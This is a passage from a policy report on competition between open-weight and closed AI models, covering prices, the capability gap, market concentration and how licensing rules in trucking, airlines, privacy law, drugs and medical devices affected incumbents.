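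Customers don't choose models on price and benchmark scores alone. Nagle and Yue found that many users paid for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and scored better. They estimate that moving those users to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent and saved customers about $24.8 billion market-wide in 2025. The savings figure is shaky because it extrapolates from a gateway with under 1 per cent of the market and measures quality only by benchmark scores. Possible reasons for staying with closed models include the trouble of switching, trust in a brand, wariness of Chinese models and real merits that the benchmarks miss, but Nagle and Yue can't separate their effects. Whatever the reasons, competition from cheaper open models did not force the closed labs to match their prices.

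Their list prices support the same conclusion. Among the models that Demirer and colleagues tracked, closed ones changed price in 0.9 per cent of weeks and open ones in 10.5 per cent, weighted by use. Most closed models keep their launch price until the labs retire them, and their successors tend to launch at a similar price. Customers still gain, because the successors are better. The lowest price for a model of GPT-4's ability fell about a thousandfold in two years. Open weights presumably caused some of that fall, but cheaper computing and competition among the closed labs would have caused some of it anyway, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

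### The capability gap

Most estimates put the best open model three to seven months behind the best closed one. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. That gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. Nagle and Yue found that the time open models took to match each closed leader on the graduate science test fell from 27 weeks for early 2024 to 13 weeks for early 2025. This rapid narrowing seems to have levelled off since then.

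The lag is longer for some kinds of work. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was about seven months on a visual-reasoning test based on furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months for hacking skills in October. Britain's AI Security Institute put the hacking lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On expert-graded professional tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 63 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the closed lead, because many of the improvements users notice don't appear in them.

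A four-month lag matters a great deal to some customers and not at all to others. Mozilla describes the lag in terms of how long tasks would take a person. Both open and closed models manage tasks under eight hours, neither manages tasks beyond about twelve, and only closed models manage those in between. A firm with twenty-minute tasks therefore gains nothing by paying more for a closed model, while a firm with ten-hour programming tasks has no open alternative for a few months at a time. Most traffic in 2025 was of the first kind. Even at the 90th percentile, the models people used on OpenRouter scored well below the best available.

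### How readily users switch

Gateway customers can change models by editing one line of code, and they often do. Three in four of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway moved at least a tenth of their traffic to different models between June and July 2026. By November, the half-life of a model there was six weeks, according to *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026). When Fable 5 came back in July after a three-week suspension under US export controls, its traffic soon returned to the old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new to it. Many of the earlier customers had apparently switched to other models and stayed with them.

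Gateway users have chosen to make switching easy, so they are a poor guide to everyone else. Demirer and colleagues also examined company-level records from Microsoft's cloud, where the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90 per cent of their traffic to a single model, so they seem to have been trying out alternatives more than dividing their work.

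Developers often find running open models a bigger obstacle than the models' quality. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, yet open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. When asked about problems, 27 per cent named infrastructure costs and 26 per cent named security or compliance, while only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it has some interest in showing that quality isn't the main problem, though the results are hardly flattering to open models.

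### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

Two open-weight releases came close enough to the frontier to test whether such models constrain the closed labs. One was DeepSeek's R1, published on 20 January 2025. It cost a small fraction of the price of OpenAI's o1, the first widely used model to reason at length before answering, and roughly matched its performance.

The best-remembered effect was on the stock market, where Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value, some $590 billion, on 27 January. Nvidia sells chips, and its fall reflected a fear that AI would need fewer of them. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so that day's prices provide almost no evidence about competition between models.

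OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence. On 31 January it released o3-mini, priced 63 per cent below the o1-mini model it replaced, and gave free users access to a reasoning model for the first time. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1 came out, so R1 can't have prompted the model, though it may have affected the price and the free access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that day that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and in August OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February at the same price as its predecessor.

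The closed labs did not lose much revenue either. DeepSeek was the most used developer of open-weight models on OpenRouter in 2025, but in one September week it earned $76,000 there while Anthropic earned $2.7 million. R1 had little effect on what businesses paid, though it may have changed what OpenAI gave away and what it published.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, was a harder test because it competed for the closed labs' best-paid work, long programming and office tasks that a model does on its own. According to Vercel, K3's daily traffic tripled between launch week and the end of the month. Earlier open models had gained traffic but not spending. K3 and GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, together more than doubled the open share of spending, at over eleven times DeepSeek's price per token.

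Vercel describes the demand for K3 as new rather than diverted because Moonshot's older models declined only slightly, but K3 could still have taken demand from other companies. The closed labs did lose share, and Google accounted for most of the loss. K3's work most resembles Anthropic's, yet Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61 per cent in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), to 65 per cent in July, and the premium on its tokens over everyone else's widened from 3.4 to 4.4 times. The return of Fable 5 in July explains some of this, and two weeks is a short time for K3 to have taken business from Anthropic.

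Did anyone cut prices? The average price per token on the gateway fell 13.6 per cent in July, but it would have stayed flat if customers had kept to June's mix of models. In August it fell another 23.2 per cent, as Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported. The July prices show what lay behind that. With the July average set at 1, open tokens cost 0.24 and closed tokens 1.43. Raising the open share from 36 to 56 per cent at those prices gives

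0.56 × 0.24 + 0.44 × 1.43 ≈ 0.76,

a fall of about 24 per cent. The shift to open models accounts for the entire drop, and no general price cut by the closed labs is needed to explain it.

So customers who left saved money, and those who stayed paid about as much as before. This still checks the labs somewhat, because a lab with nothing cheap to sell loses business. GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, accounted for 85 per cent of the traffic OpenAI gained in July. The effect is hard to find at the top of the market. Vercel thinks buyers first decide how good a model the task needs, then compare prices within that tier. If so, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Opus were never competing. K3 and GLM 5.2 are the first open models to sell much in the upper tier, and a few months of data can't show whether they will bring its prices down.

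### Concentration without any restriction

The United States has no general rule against publishing model weights, so today's market shows roughly how concentrated AI is without one. Measured by spending, it is very concentrated, and release restrictions cannot have caused this. Anthropic's 65 per cent share of spending on Vercel's gateway by itself adds more than 4,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

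Computing power is the most likely cause. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and people who know how to use them. Demirer and colleagues counted 75 developers of open models on OpenRouter by December 2025 but only 10 developers of closed models, and the number of closed developers had not grown since April. Limited access to chips also constrains open developers, including the Chinese labs, which constantly complain about it.

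In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that publishing a model does not reduce this concentration. Someone who downloads a model still needs chips, mostly Nvidia's, and usually cloud computing, mostly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They add that large firms use openness to their own advantage. Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, the free software in which most developers build AI, made it easy for those companies to absorb outsiders' work, and talk of openness has helped firms argue against regulation. They accept that open weights let people inspect and adapt a model, but argue that this doesn't make the industry democratic.

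Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a narrower version of the argument in a 2025 interview, where he called open source a red herring. He said that large models are hard and expensive to run, so somebody has to host them in the cloud whether or not the weights are public, and that he judges a rival's model by how good it is. His point about expense holds for K3, whose 1.56 terabytes of weights don't fit into the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which hold about 1.1 terabytes in total. Mozilla calculates that the best open model that runs on one server scores ten points below the top of its index, and the best that runs on a single chip scores twenty-three points below.

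Unlike a closed model, which has one seller, an open-weight model can have many. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The number of hosts on the platform rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces to make open-weight models easy* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks among more than 80 hosts for each request. This is the contestable market that theory predicts, and it answers Amodei's argument as far as price is concerned.

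This kind of competition is less widespread than the DeepSeek example suggests. Of the open models that Demirer and colleagues examined, 137 had a single host and only 14 had ten or more. Prices for the same open model also varied between hosts far more than one would expect for identical goods. Open weights spread control over models, but every host still buys chips from the same few suppliers, so Widder, Whittaker and West remain right about hardware.

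### A supply that rests on a few sponsors

Open-weight developers pay to train models that others can download for free. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimated developers' motives from releases on Hugging Face, using an economic model in which a developer chooses how open to be and application builders then choose whose model to adopt. It found that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate cost. Developers must therefore be releasing models for some later advantage, and they may stop once they gain it or give up on it.

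Only a few open-weight developers matter much. Among the ten with the most traffic on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues attribute 14.4 trillion tokens to DeepSeek, 5.6 trillion to Alibaba's Qwen and 4.0 trillion to Meta. Those three accounted for 71 per cent of the ten developers' total. Alibaba and Meta have since begun to withhold the weights of newer models, though no law required it. New suppliers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon have more than filled the gap so far.

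Sponsors can also tighten the terms without withdrawing. K3's licence terms on resale give Moonshot some say over which big hosts compete with it. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the list price of output on its own service by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such rise by an open developer in Mozilla's records. Customers can avoid such a rise if other hosts are free to offer the same weights, but they largely can't if the licence keeps the large hosts out.

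The motives of the Chinese sponsors are the hardest to judge. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* suggests that some labs may be saving on research by distilling closed models, and that Chinese industrial policy may be covering part of their costs, although outsiders can't establish how much. If either is true, the supply of open models depends on decisions in Beijing or on how well the closed labs guard their outputs. Lambert expects the frontier to become an oligopoly like today's cloud market regardless of release rules. In an earlier post on Interconnects, his newsletter, he forecasts that open models will create more value in total, spread thinly over many companies.

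### What a restriction would remove, and from whom

The effect of a limit on releases depends first on whose models it covers. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. All four of the labs that Vercel counts as open-weight are also Chinese. A licensing rule that bound only American developers would put Ergo's successors at risk but leave most current use untouched. A ban on hosting or using Chinese models would remove most of what American customers now run. Such a ban is therefore a much greater threat to competition today, although critics of restriction have written more about licensing rules.

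Nagle and Yue estimate that moving every user of an open model to a comparable closed one would have cost between $350 million and $1.23 billion in 2025, or 1 to 3.5 per cent of a market they put at $35 billion. Open models have a much larger share of use now. At July 2026 prices on Vercel's gateway, sending all the open traffic to closed models at the average closed price would have raised total spending by 43 per cent. That is an upper limit, because people who chose DeepSeek would be unlikely to switch to a model as expensive as Opus. The cheapest DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price, and GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth. If all of V4 Flash's traffic, nearly a fifth of the total, had gone to GPT-5-Nano, overall spending would have risen by only about 2 per cent, though those customers would have paid 2.7 times as much.

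We can estimate the effect on concentration in the same rough way, by supposing that the open labs disappeared from the gateway in July and their customers moved to the closed labs in proportion to those labs' existing shares.

| Herfindahl-Hirschman index, Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | With open-weight labs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| By tokens | 1,800 to 2,000 | 2,850 to 3,130 |
| By spending (Anthropic's share alone) | 4,240 | 5,070 |

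Measured by tokens, the market is near the threshold for "highly concentrated" with open-weight models and far above it without them. Measured by spending, it is far above the threshold either way. These figures cover only one gateway and leave out people who run models on their own machines.

The loss would build up gradually, because downloaded copies would keep working. If new open releases stopped, a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months within a year. In July, 81 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models that had not been there six months earlier. Customers might keep old models longer if nothing newer were free, but anyone whose work needs a recent model would have to go to a closed lab.

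Limits on open-weight releases would first hurt companies with large volumes of simple work, such as makers of consumer assistants, along with hosts like Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten and the firms whose customized models those hosts run. Buyers of the most expensive models would notice little at first, because they already pay high prices while open weights are freely available. But they would lose the chance that K3 and its successors eventually bring those prices down.

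## What have licensing and approval rules done to competition in other industries?

The United States has no long record of licensing AI models, so people debating how licensing would affect competition use examples from elsewhere. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned against creating a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they must all follow food safety and labour rules.

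Any restaurant that follows the hygiene code can get its permit. Until 1980, though, federal officials could reject a competent trucking company because existing companies already served the route. Economists built much of the theory of regulatory capture on rules like the trucking rule, and some of the disagreement about AI comes from applying that theory to rules that work more like a hygiene code.

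### Capture as a theory

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Firms gain a lot from a favourable rule and organize to get it, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it. Stigler also argues that firms often ask for limits on entry instead of money because a cash subsidy would attract new competitors, who would take a share of it. American oil refiners, for example, accepted import quotas that cost the public $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to them.

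An industry may also want the state to restrict a substitute for its product. This part of the theory is the closest to the complaint about open weights. Stigler's example was trucks, which railways disliked. By the early 1930s every American state limited their weight. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railway journeys were long enough that trucks hardly competed with them. In Texas and Louisiana a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore replace the train. The three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

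The theory allows for smaller firms to benefit more from regulation than the largest ones. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms had political strength out of proportion to their output.

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, generalized the argument in 1976. In his model a politician wants votes, V. Votes fall as the regulated price p rises, because customers object, and increase with the industry's profit π, because the industry gives its support in return. The politician's best price satisfies

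−∂V/∂p = (∂V/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

The left side is the votes that a slightly higher price would lose among customers, and the right side is the votes that the extra profit would gain. At the monopoly price, profit is at its peak, so dπ/dp is zero and the politician can please customers with a small price cut that barely reduces the industry's profit. An influential industry therefore gets a price between the competitive and monopoly levels.

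Peltzman's later view is milder than Stigler's. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. One of his examples is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer but drove out many small ones with its paperwork. The number of small American banks had been falling since the 1980s, though, so the law can't account for all of the decline. A retrospective in ProMarket, which the University of Chicago's Stigler Center publishes, also treats Stigler's most famous sentence as an overclaim. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) surveyed 35 years of theory and tests and concluded that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was scarce.

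### Trucks and airlines

Congress put interstate trucking under a federal commission in 1935. Companies already on the road got certificates more or less automatically. A newcomer had to show that the public needed its service, and existing carriers could object at the hearing. George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" noted that the number of licensed carriers then fell for decades, even as the freight they carried grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications a year came in. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled air routes and fares, admitted no new trunk airline between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to run scheduled domestic services, and granted none.

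When newcomers can't get a new operating certificate, existing ones acquire a market price. The economist Thomas Gale Moore reports that trucking certificates sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars before Congress loosened the rules in 1980, and were worth close to nothing afterwards. The price before 1980 roughly measures the profit the rules protected. If a certificate lets its owner earn $30,000 a year more than in an open market, and buyers want a 10 per cent return, they will pay about $300,000 for it.

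Freight rates support the same conclusion. Congress had exempted some goods, mainly farm produce, and by Moore's account shipping them cost 20 to 40 per cent less than shipping the same products under regulation. Real rates for full truckloads fell by about a quarter from 1977, just before the commission began to relax its controls, to 1982. By 1990 there were more than 40,000 licensed carriers, over twice as many as in 1980.

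The Board had no power over flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares with and without its control. In the early 1970s, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about half as much as flights of similar length between states. Congress removed controls on entry and fares in 1978, and Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that passengers paid 22 per cent less than they would have under continued regulation. Many new airlines entered the market, but most failed or merged, and four companies now carry more than two-thirds of domestic traffic. Removing limits on AI releases could likewise lower prices without producing a market of many small firms, since the cost of computing power favours large developers whatever the release rules are.

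These controls also added little to the safety that other rules provided. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, inspected aircraft before and after 1978, and the rate of fatal accidents kept falling, even though defenders of the controls had argued that fierce competition would make companies skimp on maintenance. Fatal crashes per mile involving large trucks fell too. Trucking and airlines are the clearest cases of entrenchment, but they are weak evidence about safety rules. The bills now before Congress would not make an AI developer prove that the public needs another model.

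### Privacy law and small suppliers

The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gave people rights over their personal data and allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. It didn't require companies to get a licence, so its effects show how legal duties alone can affect competition.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. On each visit they recorded which outside companies the site used for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and hosting. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began on 25 May, sites had cut their links to these suppliers by 15 per cent, and three-quarters of the cuts fell within two days of the deadline. Sites mostly dropped small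 suppliers and kept large ones, which made the market 17 per cent more concentrated. Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase.

Compliance costs alone don't explain the rise in concentration. A website shares legal responsibility for how its visitors' data is handled, so it has reason to prefer a supplier that looks safe. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by about as much whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites' own choices caused the rise. AI customers could react similarly. If a hospital were liable for the mistakes of a model it used, it might pay for a closed model whose developer offered a contract and a guarantee, even if a free one worked equally well.

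By the end of 2018, however, both the number of links and the concentration had returned to their starting levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6 per cent fewer suppliers and concentration was 6.3 per cent higher. Regulators had paid most attention to advertising, but they fined nobody in the industry until late 2020. Perhaps websites went back to their old suppliers because sites that had kept theirs went unpunished. The use of such suppliers had also been growing for years, which would have hidden part of any lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues had no comparable group of unaffected sites, so they trusted the one-week figures more.

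In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and cut new app launches by 47 per cent. Because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, the lost apps included some that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. The researchers estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose nearly a third of the benefit they get from apps.

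A reply from researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that the European law caused the fall in the number of apps on Google's Play Store. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and in 2018 it carried out its largest purge yet. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store was subject to the same law but had about as many apps in the second quarter of 2018 as in the first. Europe also brought in less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to have removed a third of its apps.

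The Apple comparison makes it hard to believe the figure for exits. The removal of old apps less easily explains the fall in new ones, though Google was also tightening its checks on new apps at the time. A survey of 650 German developers provides more direct evidence of some effect. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had finished. The survey covered only developers still in business, so it leaves out any that gave up entirely. Apps became less intrusive after 2018, although Janßen and colleagues note that this partly continued an earlier trend.

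### Drug approval

Since 1938 American companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to prove that it works. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching the market each year by more than half.

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) compared how stricter rules in the United States affected small and large companies. Because research productivity was also falling in other countries, Thomas used trends in Britain to estimate what would have happened without those rules. He found that small American companies suffered what he called devastating reductions in research productivity. The largest companies had only a moderate decline, and the sales they gained from reduced competition more than made up for it. Critics of AI licensing predict a similar effect.

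Drug approval rules also benefited the public. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the weaker 1938 law, while the drug caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children elsewhere. The 1962 law led to a review of about 3,400 medicines that companies had introduced since 1938, and the reviewers judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. So a count of products that disappear from a market, or never reach it, overstates the loss, because some of those products don't work.

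### Medical devices and lighter approval

Medical devices are a better test, because the FDA has eased its rules for some types and not for others. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. A company with a high-risk device usually needs clinical evidence and premarket approval, which cost an average of $75 million in a survey of 204 mostly young firms. For a moderate-risk device, the company usually has to show only that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. For a low-risk device, it generally only has to register the factory.

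In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared medical device types that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class with similar types that it moved later or not at all.

| Move | Innovation | Firms new to devices | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| High to moderate (e.g. soft contact lenses) | Patents and FDA submissions up 140–315% | Up 600% | No significant change |
| Moderate to low (e.g. ventilator tubing) | Modest rise in patents | Up 72% | Significant fall |

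Small firms with little regulatory experience increased their innovation most. The price of outpatient procedures that used the low-risk devices fell by 32 per cent after the FDA eased its rules. But lighter approval also helped established companies. After the FDA moved devices from high to moderate risk, five times as many established companies entered device types that were new to them, so the strict rules had also been protecting these companies from competition with one another.

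Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries partly to liability. A manufacturer that had complied with the moderate-class rules could cite its compliance as a defence in court. Removing the rules removed that defence, which made careless design more expensive. Large companies improved safety more than small ones, which can escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. When the FDA later eased its rules again, after companies had already lost the defence, Rogers found no detectable change in safety. That is what one would expect if the threat of lawsuits had caused the earlier improvement.

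The FDA had picked established types of device whose risks it understood, so this doesn't mean it could have dropped its rules for every device. Rogers finds that easing the rules early, while engineers are still discovering how a device fails, can increase the danger. Frontier AI models are at that early stage. An approval rule might therefore be justified for the newest models but do little except protect incumbents when applied to models whose abilities are a few years old.

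Approval can also discourage firms from going first. Ariel Stern, then at Harvard Business School, studied three decades of FDA records and found in 2017 that the first medical device of a new type spent about 34 per cent longer in approval than the next one. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* puts the delay at 16 to 21 per cent of the time the first firm could expect to have the market to itself. Small firms were less likely to go first, presumably because they could least afford to wait. The device's technical novelty explained little of the delay. Approval became faster once the FDA had published clear guidelines, so much of the delay seems to have arisen because neither the FDA nor the firms knew what evidence would be enough.

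The first drug for a disease tends to be approved faster than later ones, while the first device of its kind tends to be approved more slowly. An AI agency might follow either pattern. If it treated the first model with a new ability like a new device, closed labs would bear most of the delay, because they usually develop new abilities first. Open-weight developers could then follow an approval process that the closed labs had already worked through.

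### The economy as a whole

Studies of regulation in general disagree about its effect on competition. In *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon examined how strongly new firms respond to profitable opportunities, as measured by Tobin's Q, the ratio of what investors will pay for an industry's firms to what it would cost to replace their assets. A high ratio should attract entrants. It did in the United States until the late 1990s, when the response fell to zero. They found that regulation and lobbying could explain the change, but technology and economies of scale could not.

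In *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, Shikhar Singla used machine learning to extract compliance costs from federal regulatory documents since 1970. Higher costs were associated with lower sales and profits for small firms, but higher sales and profits for large firms. He estimates that regulation explains 31 to 37 per cent of the rise in market power. He also found that large firms opposed regulation in general but supported rules that would hurt smaller rivals.

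Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok reached the opposite conclusion in 2018. They used counts of restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in the federal rules that apply to each industry, and found that start-ups had declined about as much in lightly regulated industries as in heavily regulated ones. Tabarrok is an unlikely defender of regulation, since his blog later endorsed Jeremy Howard's essay against AI licensing.

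The results conflict less than they seem to, because a rule could move sales from small firms to large ones without changing the number of firms that start up each year. Word counts also give a rule about the size of print on a label as much weight as one that requires a clinical trial. Singla's cost estimates address this, but they depend on how well software can extract costs from legal documents, and in all three studies it is hard to separate the effect of regulation from other changes in an industry. The studies give some reason to expect AI rules to favour large firms, but they can't be used to estimate by how much, because they average over thousands of rules that have little in common with a limit on releasing software.

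Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated how much of each job consists of complying with government rules, then added up the wages for that work. Compliance took about 1.3 per cent of the average American firm's wage bill between 2002 and 2014. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at both smaller and larger ones. Small businesses are often exempt from rules, and very large ones can spread the cost. The estimate may understate the burden on small firms, since it leaves out what they pay outside lawyers. The same pattern in AI would put the heaviest burden on challengers that are too big for an exemption but much smaller than Google, which are the companies most likely to threaten the incumbents.

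### Does a gain for incumbents prove capture?

Stigler thought one could infer a law's true purpose from its effects. By his reasoning, if large drug companies gained from stricter approval rules, they probably wanted those rules and got them. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas made a similar argument in 1987. They found that workplace-safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more than large ones, and they called the result predation.

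Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed mathematically why the inference fails. He imagined a regulator on whom companies have no influence, and who has to decide when to stop testing a product and approve it. Waiting brings more information, but patients and companies grow impatient. The harm seen in testing up to time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the product's true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ measures how noisy the tests are. The regulator can't observe μ directly and has to estimate it from X.

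Firms that the regulator knows well have an advantage here, because it starts with a better idea of how dangerous their products are likely to be. A simplified version shows how large this can be. Suppose the regulator approves a safe-looking product as soon as the variance of its estimate of μ falls to 0.5, and that σ² is 4 per month of testing. If the variance is v at the start, after t months it is

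1 / (1/v + t/4)

The variance takes seven months to fall to 0.5 for an unknown firm with v = 4, but only four months for a familiar firm with v = 1. In Carpenter's full model, the regulator has no fixed standard and weighs the value of waiting at each moment, but the familiar firm still tends to win approval sooner, even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average. The regulator also approves the first product for a disease faster than later ones, including better ones, because patients press hardest when they have no treatment. Large firms benefit because they are often first, and they can survive a delay that would bankrupt a start-up.

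The evidence on drugs fits this account. Mary Olson found that between 1990 and 1992, the FDA approved drugs faster when they came from firms with more employees and more past applications. According to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, a 2012 study by Kim found faster approval for firms with a strong scientific reputation, after controlling for their size and political contributions. The advantage was greatest where the FDA had most reason to be unsure about the drug. A regulator relying on reputation would produce this pattern, while bought influence would not obviously do so.

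Honest regulators can also make different mistakes about large and small firms. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, models a company that decides how much to test its product before submitting it. When testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms and reject good ones from small firms, and when testing is long, the pattern reverses.

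An agency that reviewed AI models would soon know OpenAI, Anthropic and Google very well, and might approve their models faster than an unknown laboratory's even without any lobbying. Review could therefore entrench incumbents even if officials were honest, which supports the critics' case. But it also means critics can't cite the incumbents' advantage as proof that the incumbents arranged it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused much of the shift. Accusers usually offer a motive instead of this last proof. In the United States, airline regulation comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there Carpenter and Moss think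 proof that airlines caused the policy remains elusive.

The evidence is weaker in other famous cases. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep rivals off the air. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a search of the historical record found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision. In the cotton industry, large mills that had paid for equipment to meet a federal limit on cotton dust stopped asking for changes to it, and the economist Kip Viscusi presumed they liked the costs it imposed on newcomers. He may have been right about the motive, but brown lung, the disease caused by the dust, also became much rarer.

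A captured rule can still be worth keeping. If its benefits are B, its ordinary costs are K and the damage from industry influence is C, the public is better off with the rule as long as

B − K − C > 0

Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when it isn't. They suspect that strong capture is rare, and they think companies now try to weaken rules more often than they try to use them against rivals. Getting a useful AI safety rule dropped would also be capture, and companies that publish weights could be the ones pressing for it.

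### Which features protect incumbents

Incumbents gain most from permits that officials can refuse to competent newcomers. No current American proposal would limit the number of AI developers, but a slow agency could limit it by accident. A ten-month wait, like the one for moderate-risk devices, would be very damaging because most use goes to models less than six months old. If closed and open models faced the same review, the gap between them would not necessarily grow. Open models would fall further behind if only they had to wait, or if the agency dealt with familiar companies first.

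Fixed costs do less harm when a firm can recover them from sales. A device company can recover the $24 million it spends on approval through its prices, but a developer that gives its model away can't. Agency discretion is a separate problem, since a firm that doesn't know what evidence an agency will accept must set aside time and money for the worst case. Stern's result on published guidelines suggests that agencies can reduce this burden without lowering their standards.

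Exemptions for existing companies or products can either limit competition or preserve it. In trucking and aviation, Congress gave certificates to the existing companies, which protected them from competition for forty years. An exemption for existing products preserves competition if anyone may make them. If a law applied only to new AI models, the weights people have already downloaded would remain a source of competition, though those models would become outdated.

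None of these industries is a close match for publishing weights.

| Industry | What held rivals back | Similar AI rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking and airlines | Officials could refuse a competent newcomer | A licence at an agency's discretion | No proposal requires proof that the public needs another model |
| Suppliers to websites | Customers' fear of legal trouble | Liability for businesses that use a model | A downloaded model may have no supplier to reassure the customer |
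| Drugs | Long and expensive trials | Safety tests before release | A patent lets the company recover the cost |
| Medical devices | Cost and delay of review | Review that depends on a model's abilities | A manufacturer can recall a device |

The nearest parallel may be colchicine, a drug used against gout for centuries. American companies sold it for decades without FDA approval because it was on the market before the 1938 law. Any company could make it, so it cost about nine cents a pill. Nobody had much reason to pay for modern trials, since every competitor could have used the results. To get them done, the FDA offered a temporary exclusive right to sell the drug. One company ran the trials and won approval in 2009. It soon raised the price to nearly five dollars and sued to remove competing versions, as Aaron Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon described in the *New England Journal of Medicine*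 in 2010. Later that year the FDA ordered the unapproved versions off the market. The trials showed that a lower dose worked as well and had fewer side effects, but patients paid more than fifty times as much for the drug.

Open-weight models have the same difficulty, because whoever pays to test one bears the cost alone while everyone who downloads it benefits. An exclusive right to sell the model would help the developer recover that cost, but the model would no longer be open. A safety test that cost a small fraction of the training would probably not stop the largest developers, such as Moonshot and Amazon, which already pay to train models that they give away. A university or a small company that wanted to publish a model would more likely need someone else to pay for the test.

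## What happened when governments restricted encryption and research on dangerous pathogens?

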